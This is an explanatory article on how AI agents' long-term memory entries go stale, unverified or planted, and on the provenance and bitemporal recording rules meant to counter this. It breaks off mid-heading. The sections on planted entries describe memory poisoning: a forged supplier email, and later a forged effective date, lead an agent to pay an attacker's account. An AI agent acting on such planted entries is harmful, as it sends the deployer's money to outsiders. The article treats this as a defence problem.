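# Retention, provenance and expiry rules for the long-term memory of AI agents

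## How AI agents keep long-term memories and how bad ones cause harm

An AI agent's long-term memory is information that it stores outside its underlying model and can read again in later sessions. Each stored item, called an entry, may be a fact about a supplier, a user's preference, a summary of past work or a procedure that worked before. Entries save people from explaining the same thing twice, but some are wrong, and they can affect what the agent does weeks or months after anyone last looked at them. Rules on provenance, retention and expiry are meant to keep wrong entries from affecting what the agent does. Provenance is the record of where an entry came from, who or what wrote it, and when. Retention is how long a system keeps an entry, and expiry is the automatic end of its use after a set time or event. Archivists, records managers and database designers developed similar rules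 long before language models existed.

### Agents, models and sessions

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use while carrying out a task. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person to decide something. An agent filing travel expenses might transcribe the receipts, submit them, find that the company's system has flagged a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and ask whether it may look up the expense policy. For this the model needs a harness (the instructions and limits it works under), tools such as email or accounting software, and an environment (where the agent runs and the files and systems it can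 reach).

The model retains nothing from the work. Training fixes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, and ordinary use does not change them. The model can use only those parameters and the text in its context window, the limited amount of input it can process at once. Even within a single conversation, continuity usually comes from the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to call Claude is stateless by default, so an application sends the full conversation so far with every request. Developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves.

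A session is one continuous stretch of conversation or work. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". With long-term memory, software saves some text during one session and puts it back into the context window during a later one. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as what turns a stateless text generator into an adaptive agent.

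### What agents store, and where

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) divides long-term memory by function. Episodic memory holds what happened (a supplier's last delivery came two days late), semantic memory holds what is known (the supplier allows 30 days to pay), and procedural memory holds how to act (ask the finance manager before spending above a certain sum). Developers also use the word "memory" for saved workflow state, which lets an interrupted job resume. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), separates this state from long-term memory, since a supplier's bank details still matter after the run ends, unlike a retry counter.

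The simplest place to keep entries is a folder of text files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design in which the model asks to view, create, edit or delete files in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries out each request on storage it controls. Before starting a task, the model lists the directory and opens whatever looks relevant, such as the refund policy before it answers a customer's complaint. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a similar design for an agent that keeps its notes as plain files in its workspace. One file of lasting facts and decisions loads at the start of every session, while dated daily notes stay on disk for searching. The great advantage of such files is that people can open and correct them. But AAIF observes that they also accumulate old decisions, duplicates and guesses, so they become harder to trust even though they remain readable.

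When a store grows too large to load whole, the agent has to search it, and most designs search by similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts each entry into a long list of numbers (a vector), arranged so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The search converts the current question in the same way, scores every entry by the closeness of the two vectors, and returns the few with the highest scores. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the entry's vector e:

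score(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

A database built for this kind of search is a vector store.

A graph store keeps entities, such as companies and people, as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. In Zep, a memory service that uses a graph store, each fact sits on an edge, with timestamps for when it became valid or invalid and links to the source material. Many products combine several kinds of store. Mem0, another memory service, puts facts and their metadata in a SQL database, embeddings in a vector database and, if the developer wants them, relationships in a graph.

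### One entry from email to payment

In an invented example, an AI purchasing assistant handles supplier invoices for a manufacturing firm. On 12 March the assistant receives an email about payments to Arden, one of the firm's suppliers, and stores an entry based on it, "Supplier Arden is paid into the account ending 4471". On 10 July an invoice from Arden falls due, and the assistant pays it into that account.

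*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory entry into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing, and forgetting or rolling back. Four of these phases occur between the March email and the July payment.

To write a memory, a language model first goes through the email and picks out what might be useful later. The memory service of the internet company Cloudflare, for example, extracts standalone pieces of knowledge, classifies each as a fact, an event, an instruction or a task, and attaches a topic key and keywords for later searches. The resulting entry has nine words, though the email may have run to several paragraphs and included the sender's address, a signature and a reason for writing.

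During storage the system compares the new entry with what it already holds, saves the text and computes its embedding. Cloudflare also keeps the original messages word for word, so the source record (the message, document or file an entry came from) remains available for checking. Storage can also change entries. A routine clean-up might fold the nine words into a supplier profile that reads "Arden: 30-day terms, account 4471". This profile is a derived entry, meaning one made from other entries. If the email had said "I think it's 4471, but check with accounts", the profile could easily leave out the doubt. Lin and colleagues count it as an integrity failure when an authorised summariser turns a tentative claim into an apparent fact.

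Retrieval happens in July, when the assistant searches its memory for how to pay Arden. The search returns perhaps five entries, which the harness places in the context window next to the invoice. The model fills in the payment form, taking the amount from the invoice and the account from the memory entry. No step requires a person or program to open the March email again.

### Three ways the entry can be bad

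Suppose first that the email was genuine and the number correct. In June Arden changes banks and sends the firm's finance department a new account number, ending 8820. The finance department updates its system, but no one tells the assistant. The assistant's entry is now stale, meaning that it was correct when written but no longer is. The July payment bounces or sits in an old account that Arden no longer checks.

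In another version, the email came from an honest Arden sales representative who gave the account number from memory. Nobody checked it against the contract or phoned Arden's accounts office, so the entry was never verified. The number may well be right, but the firm lacks sufficient grounds for relying on it.

In the worst version, an outsider sent the email in Arden's name, and 4471 is the outsider's own account. This is a planted entry, one that an outsider caused the agent to store in order to influence it later. Security researchers call the technique memory poisoning. It is related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will process, such as an email telling the agent to forward the user's messages. An ordinary injection has to work while the agent is handling the malicious text, but a planted entry can take effect later. Lin and colleagues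 point out that the poisoning is over before the harmful action begins, perhaps weeks later and in a different task, so a check confined to either moment covers only half of the attack. More money also goes to the outsider with each new Arden invoice. A planted entry does not need to contain a command, and the Arden entry is a plain statement about a bank account, which is one reason why screening the text of entries catches so little.

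The categories overlap but need different remedies. Nobody has honestly checked a planted entry, and an entry verified in March can be stale by July. A notice of the change of bank would correct the stale entry, while a telephone call to Arden, on a number the firm already had, would confirm or correct the unverified entry and expose the planted one.

### Why similarity search ranks them alike

The similarity score depends only on the text of the question and the text of the entry. The three bad versions and the correct one all store the same nine words, so they have the same embedding and receive the same score for any question. A better embedding model would not help, because the entries differ only in events outside the text: a change of bank, a phone call that never happened, a forged sender.

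Even if the assistant learns of the new account and stores a second entry, "Supplier Arden is paid into the account ending 8820", it may still rank the old one first when it searches its memory. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of a question about which team a cyclist rides for now. The question names the rider but not the team, so the old and new statements match it about equally well, and incidental differences in wording decide which comes first. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a case very close to Arden's, in which one note puts a service on port 8000 and a later note puts it on port 8080. The two notes differ in a single value and have almost identical embeddings. Comparing each new entry with the old ones as it arrives does not solve the problem either, because changing a digit alters the text less than harmless rewording does, so an entry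 that contradicts an old one can appear more similar to it than an entry that repeats it in other words.

Favouring recent entries is an obvious repair, but an entry's age is only loosely related to whether it is out of date. OpenClaw, for example, multiplies the relevance score in its memory search by a factor that halves every 30 days. By 10 July, 120 days after the email, the Arden entry would carry a sixteenth of its original weight, whether or not Arden had changed banks. And if the firm had held Arden's true account number since January and the forged email came in March, favouring the newer entry would mean favouring the forgery. OpenClaw also labels each entry's origin when it is written.

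### Why a longer context window does not remove the problem

Context windows have grown a great deal, but putting everything in them does not replace long-term memory. According to Lin and colleagues, a larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next session unless something saves and reloads them. Any system that does this is a long-term memory and needs the same rules.

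Suppose, though, that the firm reloads every email it has ever received. The model would then have the full March email, including the date, the sender and any hesitation in the wording, which the nine-word entry left out. It would still have no sign of the letter that went to the finance department, and a competent forgery would still look like an email from Arden. If both account numbers appeared in the emails, the model would have to choose between them. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a separate problem from retrieval. A system must find the relevant information and also select the version that currently holds, and loading more text helps only with finding it.

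### The questions a memory rule has to answer

What the assistant lacked in July was information about the entry, and the missing pieces come down to four questions.

A date on the Arden entry would help by showing that the account number was four months old. But the date of an email does not show when the account was in use, so a system that records only that date can still pay into a closed account.

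Recording that a number came from an unsolicited email rather than the signed contract would distinguish cases that similarity search does not separate. But according to Zep's documentation, provenance identifies the source of a fact without guaranteeing that the source is right. A number from a forged email can have a recorded source and still be wrong.

An entry's authority is what it is allowed to justify, from informing an answer to triggering an action. The same nine words might be good enough for telling a colleague which account Arden uses, but nowhere near good enough for sending €40,000 to it. AAIF argues that neither a web page nor a note taken from it should gain the status of an approved instruction just because it has persisted. OpenClaw advises users to record, for any note that affects later actions, when it is safe to act on and who vouches for it, but adds that such a note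 does not enforce anything. The approval settings and permissions of the surrounding software have to do that.

If entries never expire, the 4471 entry can misdirect payments for years, but if they expire after a week, the assistant has to ask for Arden's details at every invoice, which makes the memory nearly useless. Lin and colleagues note that defences can discard legitimate memories as well as harmful ones, so any assessment of a rule has to count both the good entries it removes and the bad ones it lets through.

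Records managers, who look after an organisation's files from creation to disposal, have long faced these questions. A clerk who pulls a supplier's folder after ten years cannot ask the author what a letter meant or whether it still holds, and may have to rely on it to defend a payment in court. So offices date and sign what they file, keep a letter with the correspondence around it, limit who may alter a record, and follow a retention schedule, which sets how long to keep each class of record and what to do with it afterwards. The parallel is imperfect, because agents routinely edit and merge their entries, whereas nobody may rewrite a document that an office has declared a record. The clerk can also check the letterhead, postmark and signature, but the step that reduced Arden's email to nine words discarded all comparable details. A memory system keeps such details only if its designers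 made it record them when it wrote the entry.

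## Recording when a fact was true and what replaced it

A memory entry with a single date can show when a fact became true or when it was learned, but not both. Suppose a clerk opens a letter on 10 July and reads that a supplier changed banks on 1 July. The clerk needs the first date to tell whether anyone in the office could have known about the change when a payment was made on 5 July, and the second to tell which account was right for that payment.

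### Valid time and recorded time

Database researchers worked on this problem decades before AI agents had memories. Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo, in *The TSQL2 Data Model*, count more than two dozen proposals for adding time to relational databases. Most attach a valid time to each fact, the period during which it was true in the world. Others attach a transaction time, or more plainly a recorded time, the period during which the database held the fact as current. A few support both, and their tables are called bitemporal.

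A bitemporal table never erases a row. When a correction arrives, the database writes an end date into the old row's recorded time and adds new rows with the corrected content.

In a version of the Arden example with slightly different dates, the assistant still stores account 4471 on 12 March. Arden moves to account 8820 on 1 July, but the assistant pays an invoice on 5 July and doesn't learn of the change until 10 July. From then on, a bitemporal table would hold three rows.

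| Account | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 12 March | no known end | 12 March | 10 July |
| 4471 | 12 March | 1 July | 10 July | still held |
| 8820 | 1 July | no known end | 10 July | still held |

The top row preserves what the assistant had on file until 10 July, namely that Arden used 4471 with no end in sight. The other two rows hold the corrected history. A lookup takes two dates, v for the world and r for the records, and returns every row that satisfies both conditions:

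true from ≤ v < true until

recorded from ≤ r < recorded until

Setting v to 5 July and r to today returns 8820, the correct account on 5 July. Setting both dates to 5 July returns 4471, the account the assistant's store held as current that day. The money therefore went to the wrong account even though the assistant followed its records correctly. If the table kept only valid time, it would show 8820 from 1 July, and the payment would look like a mistake or a theft. Nobody would look for the money if the table kept only recorded time, because 4471 would appear to be the right account for that day.

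The same table handles an entry that was never true. If the firm discovers on 10 July that 4471 belonged to an outsider all along, the database closes the top row and writes no later row for 4471. The closed row still shows that the store held the false number from 12 March to 10 July, so the finance department knows which payments to check.

*Semantics of Time-Varying Information* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1996) adds that a fact acquires several recorded times when one database copies it from another. If the finance department entered 8820 on 2 July and the assistant received it on 10 July, both dates are worth keeping, because the eight-day delay was the actual fault. The 2011 revision of SQL, the standard language for relational databases, improved its support for tables with periods of this kind.

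### How Graphiti adapts the scheme

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) brought both valid time and system time into agent memory with Graphiti, the graph engine behind the Zep service. Each edge in the graph has four timestamps. valid_at and invalid_at mark when the fact started and stopped being true in the world, while created_at and expired_at mark when Graphiti added the edge and when it recorded that the fact no longer held.

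When a new fact comes in, a language model checks whether it contradicts existing edges of related meaning. If two facts contradict each other over overlapping periods, Graphiti sets the old edge's invalid_at to the new edge's valid_at. According to a blog post by Zep, it also sets the old edge's expired_at to the current time. The old Arden edge would then have an invalid_at of 1 July and an expired_at of 10 July, and the new edge would have a valid_at of 1 July and a created_at of 10 July. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as settling contradictions by invalidating old facts instead of overwriting them, which preserves the history of changes.

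This history takes two edges instead of three rows, but the shorter record has small drawbacks. The invalid_at field on the old edge was blank on 5 July, so anyone reconstructing what the agent believed that day has to ignore the date now stored there. If Arden later wrote that the switch actually happened on 3 July, the edge could hold only one end date, whereas a bitemporal table would keep both versions.

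A larger difficulty is determining the valid time. In a bank's database, a person or program usually enters it. According to Zep's documentation page *Facts*, the service infers it from a message's wording and date. If a message of 15 May 2025 says that Bob started at Acme a week ago, the fact becomes valid on 8 May. If it says only that Bob works at Acme, the fact becomes valid on 15 May, although Bob may have been there for ten years. Arden's account would likewise get a start date of 12 March only because the email arrived that day. *Time and Space* (2026) makes the general point about an earlier memory design, in which a timestamp describes the memory and not the period when the fact was valid. Zep also warns that its date fields do not establish that a fact is true.

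### Deciding that two statements concern the same fact

The example so far assumes that the assistant recognizes the July message as a replacement for the March entry. In a supplier database this is easy, because both account numbers belong in the same field of the same record. But an agent's memory holds sentences, so the system has to determine whether "please remit to our new account" is a new version of an old fact, a different fact, or neither.

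StaleBench, Murshed's benchmark and the source of the earlier cyclist example, measures how much that decision matters. It draws on Wikidata, a public database, for dated facts from 2010 to 2020 about which team an athlete played for, who chaired an organisation and who owned a company. Of 5,839 candidate facts, Murshed kept the 892 that had a single value in every year and changed at least once, using 424 for tuning and 468 for testing. Murshed turned each version of a fact into a sentence, fed the sentences to a memory in chronological order with the years supplied only as metadata, and then asked for the current value of each fact. Wikidata alone determined which answer was current, so no system under test could influence its own score.

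Plain similarity search ranked an outdated value first for 53.0% of the questions and the current value first for 46.4%. Picking a version at random would give roughly the same result, since facts had about two versions on average.

An easy improvement is to take the two most similar entries and put the newer one first. This re-ranking raised the share of questions with the current value on top to 92.5%. It succeeded on 96.7% of the facts with two versions but only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more, because a pair of search results cannot contain three versions. Since re-ranking removes nothing, the top five results still contained both the current value and an outdated one for 97.4% of the questions.

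The alternative is to decide, when a sentence arrives, whether it updates a fact already in the store. If it does, it replaces the old entry, so the store keeps one entry per fact. Murshed compared several ways of recognising an update. The crudest treats the new sentence and the nearest stored entry as the same fact if their similarity passes a threshold. It ranked the current value first for 85.9% of questions. Looking for an exact match with a name on a list of known subjects reached 97.2%, nearly as good as the 97.9% of a version that received the correct matches from the answer key.

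That last result overstates how well name matching works, because the 468 test facts have 467 different subjects, so recognising the subject is almost the same as recognising the fact. In a supplier file, Arden has a bank account, payment terms, a delivery address and a contact person, and a rule that matched on "Arden" alone would let a new telephone number replace the bank account.

### Why an outdated neighbour does damage

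The language model that answers the question, which researchers call the reader, sees all five top results, so outdated values can matter even when the current one ranks first. Murshed therefore introduced a measure called contamination, the share of questions for which the top five include both a current and an outdated version of the same fact. It needs to be reported with a measure of whether the current value was retrieved, because a memory that deleted every current value would also have no contamination.

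To see what harm contamination does, Murshed built two policies that gave the same first result for each of the 468 questions. Both identified the fact a question was about and ranked its newest version first. Contamination was 99.8% for the policy that kept old versions and zero for the one that replaced them when a new version arrived.

Two models then answered from the top five results, with no dates shown. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, was right 98.3% of the time when old versions were absent and 32.7% of the time when they were present. The larger GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% and 68.4%. Both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may differ in those models. The comparison still shows a flaw in the usual way of testing memory. Scoring only the first result would rate the policies as equal, and checking whether the current value appeared anywhere in the top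 five would favour the policy that produced the worse answers.

The order of the text partly explains this. When Murshed gave Qwen2.5-14B only the current statement, it answered correctly 99.1% of the time. Adding one outdated statement before the current one reduced this to 85.0%, and adding it after reduced it to 31.4%. The model largely repeated whichever value came last. Search results usually appear with the best match first, so ranking the current version highest leaves outdated versions closest to the question. Re-ranking by date doubled how often the current value came first, but lowered this model's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, scoring 63.7% and 59.2% in the two orders, but one outdated statement still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points.

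A simple remedy is to show the dates to the model reading the memory. With the year beside each statement, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98.3% with or without the old versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% with them and 97.2% without. If the dates are reliable, an agent can keep its history and let the reading model work out which statement applies.

Two other experiments cast some doubt on that conclusion. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared explicit bitemporal edges with a history in ordinary prose. Readers answered 72 of 81 questions correctly from the edges and 79 of 81 from the prose, and the paper attributes the lower score to the edges showing the model stale values again. A difference of seven questions is weak evidence, but it suggests that how a memory presents old values matters, as well as whether it dates them.

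Poikarayil and colleagues present the stronger challenge. They used a benchmark of numbered statements and told the model in the prompt that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For each of 74 questions, they prepared two sets of four statements. One set held the latest answer and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly from the sets without an obsolete answer, but only 33 (44.6%) from the sets with one. Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. The two models' 50 wrong answers all gave the obsolete value.

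Retrieving more text did not help either. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, even though the newest statement was present every time.

An explicit ordering may have failed here, when dates worked so well in StaleBench, because both the models and the facts differ. Poikarayil and colleagues use invented updates, such as one that replaces Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, with Thomas Kyd. The obsolete answer is therefore often one the model already knows from training, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this familiarity from the effect of obsolescence. Arden's account number is in no training data, so StaleBench is probably the better guide to that case. Dates in the prompt may be a weaker safeguard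 for facts about famous people or widely used software.

### What happens when later statements use short names

People use a full name once and then shorten it. An email in March might refer to "Arden Industrial Supplies Ltd" and one in July to "Arden" or "AIS". Murshed reproduced this by shortening the subject's name wherever possible after the first statement, so "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard", but the questions still used full names. The table gives the share of questions for which the current value came first.

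| How the memory recognises a new version | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Approximate match with a list of names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Entity linker with a list of aliases | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Correct matches supplied from the answer key | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.6 judging the four nearest entries | 84.6% | 45.9% |

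Exact matching fails abruptly because the shortened statements no longer contain the string it searches for, so each one becomes a separate entry and the old version is kept. Matching by similarity threshold fails more gradually, since much of the similarity between two statements about Ebrard came from the shared name. An entity linker, a program that identifies which person or organisation a text refers to, came within about five points of perfect matching when given a complete list of aliases.

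Even perfect matching loses 15 points, because although the memory keeps the right entry, its text now reads "Ebrard", and similarity search sometimes fails to find it for a question about Marcelo Ebrard. Murshed fixed this without adding a new component, by running the linker on the question too and then looking up the entry by subject instead of by similarity. With aliases available for both the entries and the question, the figure rose to 91.2%.

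These figures assume a complete list of names. In a larger test, with 7,078 statements in the store and a linker whose list covered only the subjects of the questions, the figure for short names fell from 77.6% to 58.5%. A purchasing assistant can avoid most of this problem by tying each entry to a supplier number and a named field ("bank account"), because the firm already has a register of supplier numbers and trading names. An assistant that remembers everything a person mentions in conversation has no such register.

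Many designers would rather use a language model to decide whether two statements match, as Graphiti does to find contradictions. In Murshed's test, this did worse than the similarity threshold with both full and short names. GLM-4.6 seldom matched statements about different facts, but it often failed to match statements that belonged together, even though the right candidate was among the four it was given 97.0% of the time with full names and 86.1% with short ones. The test used one model and one prompt, and the model had no list of names, so a better setup could well narrow the gap.

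### Overwriting an entry or marking it as superseded

Once a memory system has found the old version of a fact, it can overwrite that version or keep it and mark it as superseded. When the match is correct, the choice makes little difference to the answers. With the entity linker and full names, both methods put the current value first for 97.2% of questions. Marking needed 995 entries and overwriting needed 467, but the extra storage is trivial when the entries are short sentences.

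When a new statement is matched to the wrong entry, a memory that marks old entries as replaced can undo the mistake by removing the mark, but one that overwrites them loses the original. Using the similarity threshold, the memory performed 482 overwrites, 73 of which replaced a statement about something else. After these errors, 26 facts had no surviving entry. If a message about another supplier's account had overwritten Arden's entry, the assistant could not restore it unless someone had kept the original email.

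A wrong match still does harm until someone corrects it, even if the old statement is marked as replaced rather than overwritten. With the threshold, marking scored 82.1%, slightly below overwriting at 85.9%, because a correct statement that is wrongly marked ranks below the one that displaced it. But marking lets someone repair the damage later, and for payments that seems well worth a slightly lower score. It also keeps a record of which account was on file on a particular day, which people may need for contracts, audits and disputes.

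Marking a fact as invalid helps an auditor, but it helps the agent only if search takes the mark into account. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories, and Murshed found that Graphiti's default search returned invalidated facts alongside valid ones.

A system can also postpone the decision until someone asks a question. In *MoM* (2026), the system examines pairs of retrieved messages that have different dates and a cosine similarity of at least 0.55. If a model judges that the two give different values for whatever the question is about, the system drops the earlier message. Knowing the question makes the judgement easier, and a mistake affects one answer but not the store. However, the method cannot help when the search finds only the old message, and it depends entirely on the dates being correct.

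Some facts have several correct values at once. Arden might have one account for euros and another for dollars, and a rule of one entry per fact would delete whichever the firm used less recently. Murshed tested 2,904 facts, most of which had several values over a given year. Even with perfect matching, keeping one entry per fact retrieved 89.0% of the values that were still valid, compared with 94.0% for a memory that kept everything and favoured recent entries. A memory system therefore needs to check whether a field can hold more than one value before replacing anything.

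### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Some agents keep a page of notes and rewrite the whole page after each session, so they have no separate entries to mark with dates or replace. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested how well this method preserves the current version of a fact. The agent read a series of real conversations one at a time, kept notes of up to 300 characters, and could not look back at the originals. It then answered questions about facts that had changed between conversations, such as where a friend now lived.

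OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 92% of 78 questions correctly with the full conversations in view and 77% from its own notes. GPT-4.1 scored 91% and 64%, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 82% and 63%. Patel concludes that a stronger model does not close the gap. None of these three models closed it, but the newest, GPT-5.4, had the smallest gap, and stronger models have appeared since.

Patel tested whether notes of 300 characters, or about fifty words, were too short, using GPT-4.1-mini on 25 questions. Lengthening the history from about two sessions to about 48 cut accuracy from 68% to 28%, and allowing notes 24 times as long left it at 28%. The higher limit changed what the model wrote, and every answer came out differently, but four questions improved and four got worse. With only 25 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result counts against the idea that extra storage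 alone would solve the problem.

It is less clear that the updates caused the failure. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. An agent could just as easily forget a fact that never changed. The experiment included no questions about unchanged facts, so it doesn't show how much of the forgetting is specific to facts that were replaced.

Patel also tried to train the skill with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, on 2,000 invented conversations in which a fact changed amid unrelated talk, and rewarded final answers that contained the current value. On the real conversations, which the model had never seen, its accuracy rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 correct answers to 13. Training may turn out to help a good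 deal, but this result, from a single run of a very small model, is too slight to justify relying on training in place of dated entries.

### When the dates are wrong

This scheme depends on knowing which of two statements is newer. A memory system can determine that from the dates attached to the statements or from the order in which they arrived, and Murshed tested each by shuffling it. Shuffling the dates reduced re-ranking's score from 92.5% to 48.4%, about as bad as plain similarity search. Overwriting with exact name matching stayed at 97.2% because it doesn't use the dates. Shuffling the order of arrival left re-ranking at 92.5% but reduced overwriting to 47.2%.

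Real systems rarely receive facts in completely shuffled order, but old information often arrives late. If a colleague forwards an old email thread mentioning account 4471 to the purchasing assistant on 20 July, a memory that overwrites by order of arrival will restore the closed account. When Murshed made the older statement arrive last for a quarter of the facts, the score for overwriting fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Contamination stayed at zero, so the store held only the outdated value, with no conflicting value to suggest it might be wrong.

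Overwriting a fact only when the incoming statement has a later date solved this completely, keeping the figure at 97.2% even when half the facts had a report that arrived late. With the same rule, the figure fell to 48.8% when the dates were wrong. When both the dates and the arrival order were wrong, nothing worked. Designers therefore have to decide whether to trust dates or arrival order. Rasmussen and colleagues write that Graphiti consistently prioritizes new information, based on the order in which it took the information in. This is safe only if news arrives in the order that the facts changed.

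StaleBench's errors are accidental, but an outsider could cause errors deliberately by choosing the date in a message. The store's own clock sets the recorded time, so a sender cannot easily alter it, but the valid time usually comes from the message. A forged email that reads "effective 1 August, please use our new account" supplies the date that a bitemporal memory needs. The memory would then record that the genuine account stopped being valid on 1 August and that the false one replaced it. Later dates should win only among statements from people entitled to make them, so the memory has to identify who sent each one.

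## Recording where an entry came from

The nine-word Arden entry includes nothing about the email it came from. Archivists have thought for nearly two centuries about what a document loses when it is separated from its original context, and many of their ideas can be turned into fields in a memory entry.

### What archivists keep with a record

In 1841 the French Ministry of the Interior told local archives to group documents by the body, family or person they came from. Archivists call this rule respect des fonds, where a fonds is the records of a single creator. The rule is part of the wider principle of provenance. The glossary page *provenance*, from the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, defines this principle as keeping records of different origins separate to preserve their context.

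A memory that relies on similarity search tends to mix lines from a signed contract, a finance department notice and an unsolicited email in one list. Every entry needs a field naming whoever supplied its content, though the memory doesn't need a separate store for each correspondent. If the firm later discovers that a message was forged, it can pull out everything else that came from the same address.

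In 1881 the Prussian State Archives added the rule of original order, which keeps records in the sequence their creator gave them. Suppose that ten minutes after the Arden email, the same sender wrote, "Ignore that, I need to check with accounts." The correction is next to the email in the mailbox, but the memory entry is stored without the surrounding messages. A thread identifier and a message number would let software fetch them. Archivists do not treat the rule as absolute, and the American archivist T. R. Schellenberg argued for rearranging papers when that makes them easier to understand. Software can re-sort the entries in a digital store as often as needed, provided it keeps the message numbers.

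Duranti and Guercio (1997), in *Research Issues in Archival Bond*, describe the archival bond as the network of relationships between a record and the others in the same group, and note that identical documents become distinct records once each has its own bond. If the Arden email answered a question about where to send the deposit for one tooling order, 4471 may have been right only for that deposit. The same words in Arden's contract would cover every invoice. A field naming the activity, such as "tooling order 118, deposit", would preserve the difference. A paper document's place in its folder shows the bond, but Duranti, quoted by InterPARES Trust, observes that a digital system has to state it explicitly in its metadata.

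Duranti and Guercio also reject choosing records one at a time, because removing some documents from a series damages the meaning of the rest. Archivists can keep or discard whole groups instead. An agent can hardly follow that rule, since it makes memories by picking useful sentences out of emails. It makes more sense to treat an entry as a catalogue card, which is useful as long as the file it points to still exists.

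Niu, in *Provenance* (2013), compares how archivists and computer scientists use the term. Archivists usually describe a whole collection, often long after its creation, while computer systems can capture the origin of each item automatically as they process it. Agents need a record for each entry, because one conversation can produce a dozen entries that deserve different amounts of trust. For the Arden email, though, the most useful comparison is with rare books. When cataloguers do not know who owned a book, they record the evidence, such as bookplates, signatures and notes in the margins. The equivalent here is to write "claimed sender: sales@arden.example, identity unconfirmed" rather than "source: Arden", so that the claim is not recorded as fact and someone can weigh the evidence later.

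### A provenance record for the Arden entry

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a general model for such records. *PROV-DM* (2013) describes how a piece of data came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as an email or a memory entry. An activity happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened, so the purchasing assistant and the person who wrote to it are both agents.

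The example in W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) is an online article with a chart of crime figures. One activity combined a data set with a list of regions, and another drew the chart from the result. The provenance record links the chart back to the combined data, and the combined data back to the original data set and list, so a reader who doubts the chart can see where a mistake might have entered.

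Applied to the invented Arden case, the model gives a record like this one.

| Item | Kind | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Entity | Original text, word for word; message 3 in the thread "Tooling order 118, deposit"; arrived 12 March, 09:14, through the shared invoices mailbox |
| Sender | Agent | Claimed to be sales@arden.example; identity unconfirmed |
| Extraction | Activity | Ran 12 March, 09:15; used the email |
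| Assistant | Agent | Purchasing assistant, acting for the finance department; memory-writing model version 3.2 |
| Account entry | Entity | "Supplier Arden is paid into the account ending 4471"; generated by the extraction; derived from the email |
| Clean-up | Activity | Ran 2 April, 02:00, with model version 3.3; used the account entry and an entry on payment terms |
| Supplier profile | Entity | "Arden: 30-day terms, account 4471"; generated by the clean-up; terms derived from the contract entry, account derived from the account entry |

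The table lists the sender and the assistant in separate rows because the sender supplied the content and the assistant wrote the entry. A system that recorded only the writer would name the assistant as the source of everything in its memory. Recording the model version helps the firm trace errors made in writing the entries. If the firm finds that version 3.2 tends to leave out expressions of doubt, it can list every entry that version wrote and check those first. None of the times in the table is a valid time, so the entry still needs to record the valid time separately.

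The last row lists a separate source for each half of the profile. The 30-day terms come from a signed contract and the account number from an unconfirmed email, so a single source label or confidence score for the whole profile would be wrong for one of them.

### How summaries blur the trail

Lineage is the chain of derivations that links an entry back to its source records. In the table, it runs from the profile to the account entry to the email. If the clean-up deletes the account entry after merging it, the chain between the profile and the email breaks. Lineage can also lose detail when an agent rewrites the same profile every night from the previous version. Even if every link survives, after a year the profile derives from hundreds of messages, and nothing shows which of them supplied the account number.

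When a system uses a language model to write a summary, it has to save links to the sources at the same time. It can't work backwards from the summary later, because many different emails could have led to the same line. Databases can sometimes recover sources this way. Niu describes a technique called inversion, in which a system stores a query with its result and uses them to find the rows that produced it.

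Repeated summarising also changes the content. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite turns this into "likes spicy food", a later one into "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings. That example is invented, but *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an audit of two personal agents, found real losses of this kind. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals that users had never acknowledged appeared in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. One agent, OpenJarvis, preserved limits on scope for only 4–11% of the stored proposals that had them, so an instruction to use 4471 for one deposit would usually have lost its restriction to that deposit.

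### Notes that overstate what the user claimed

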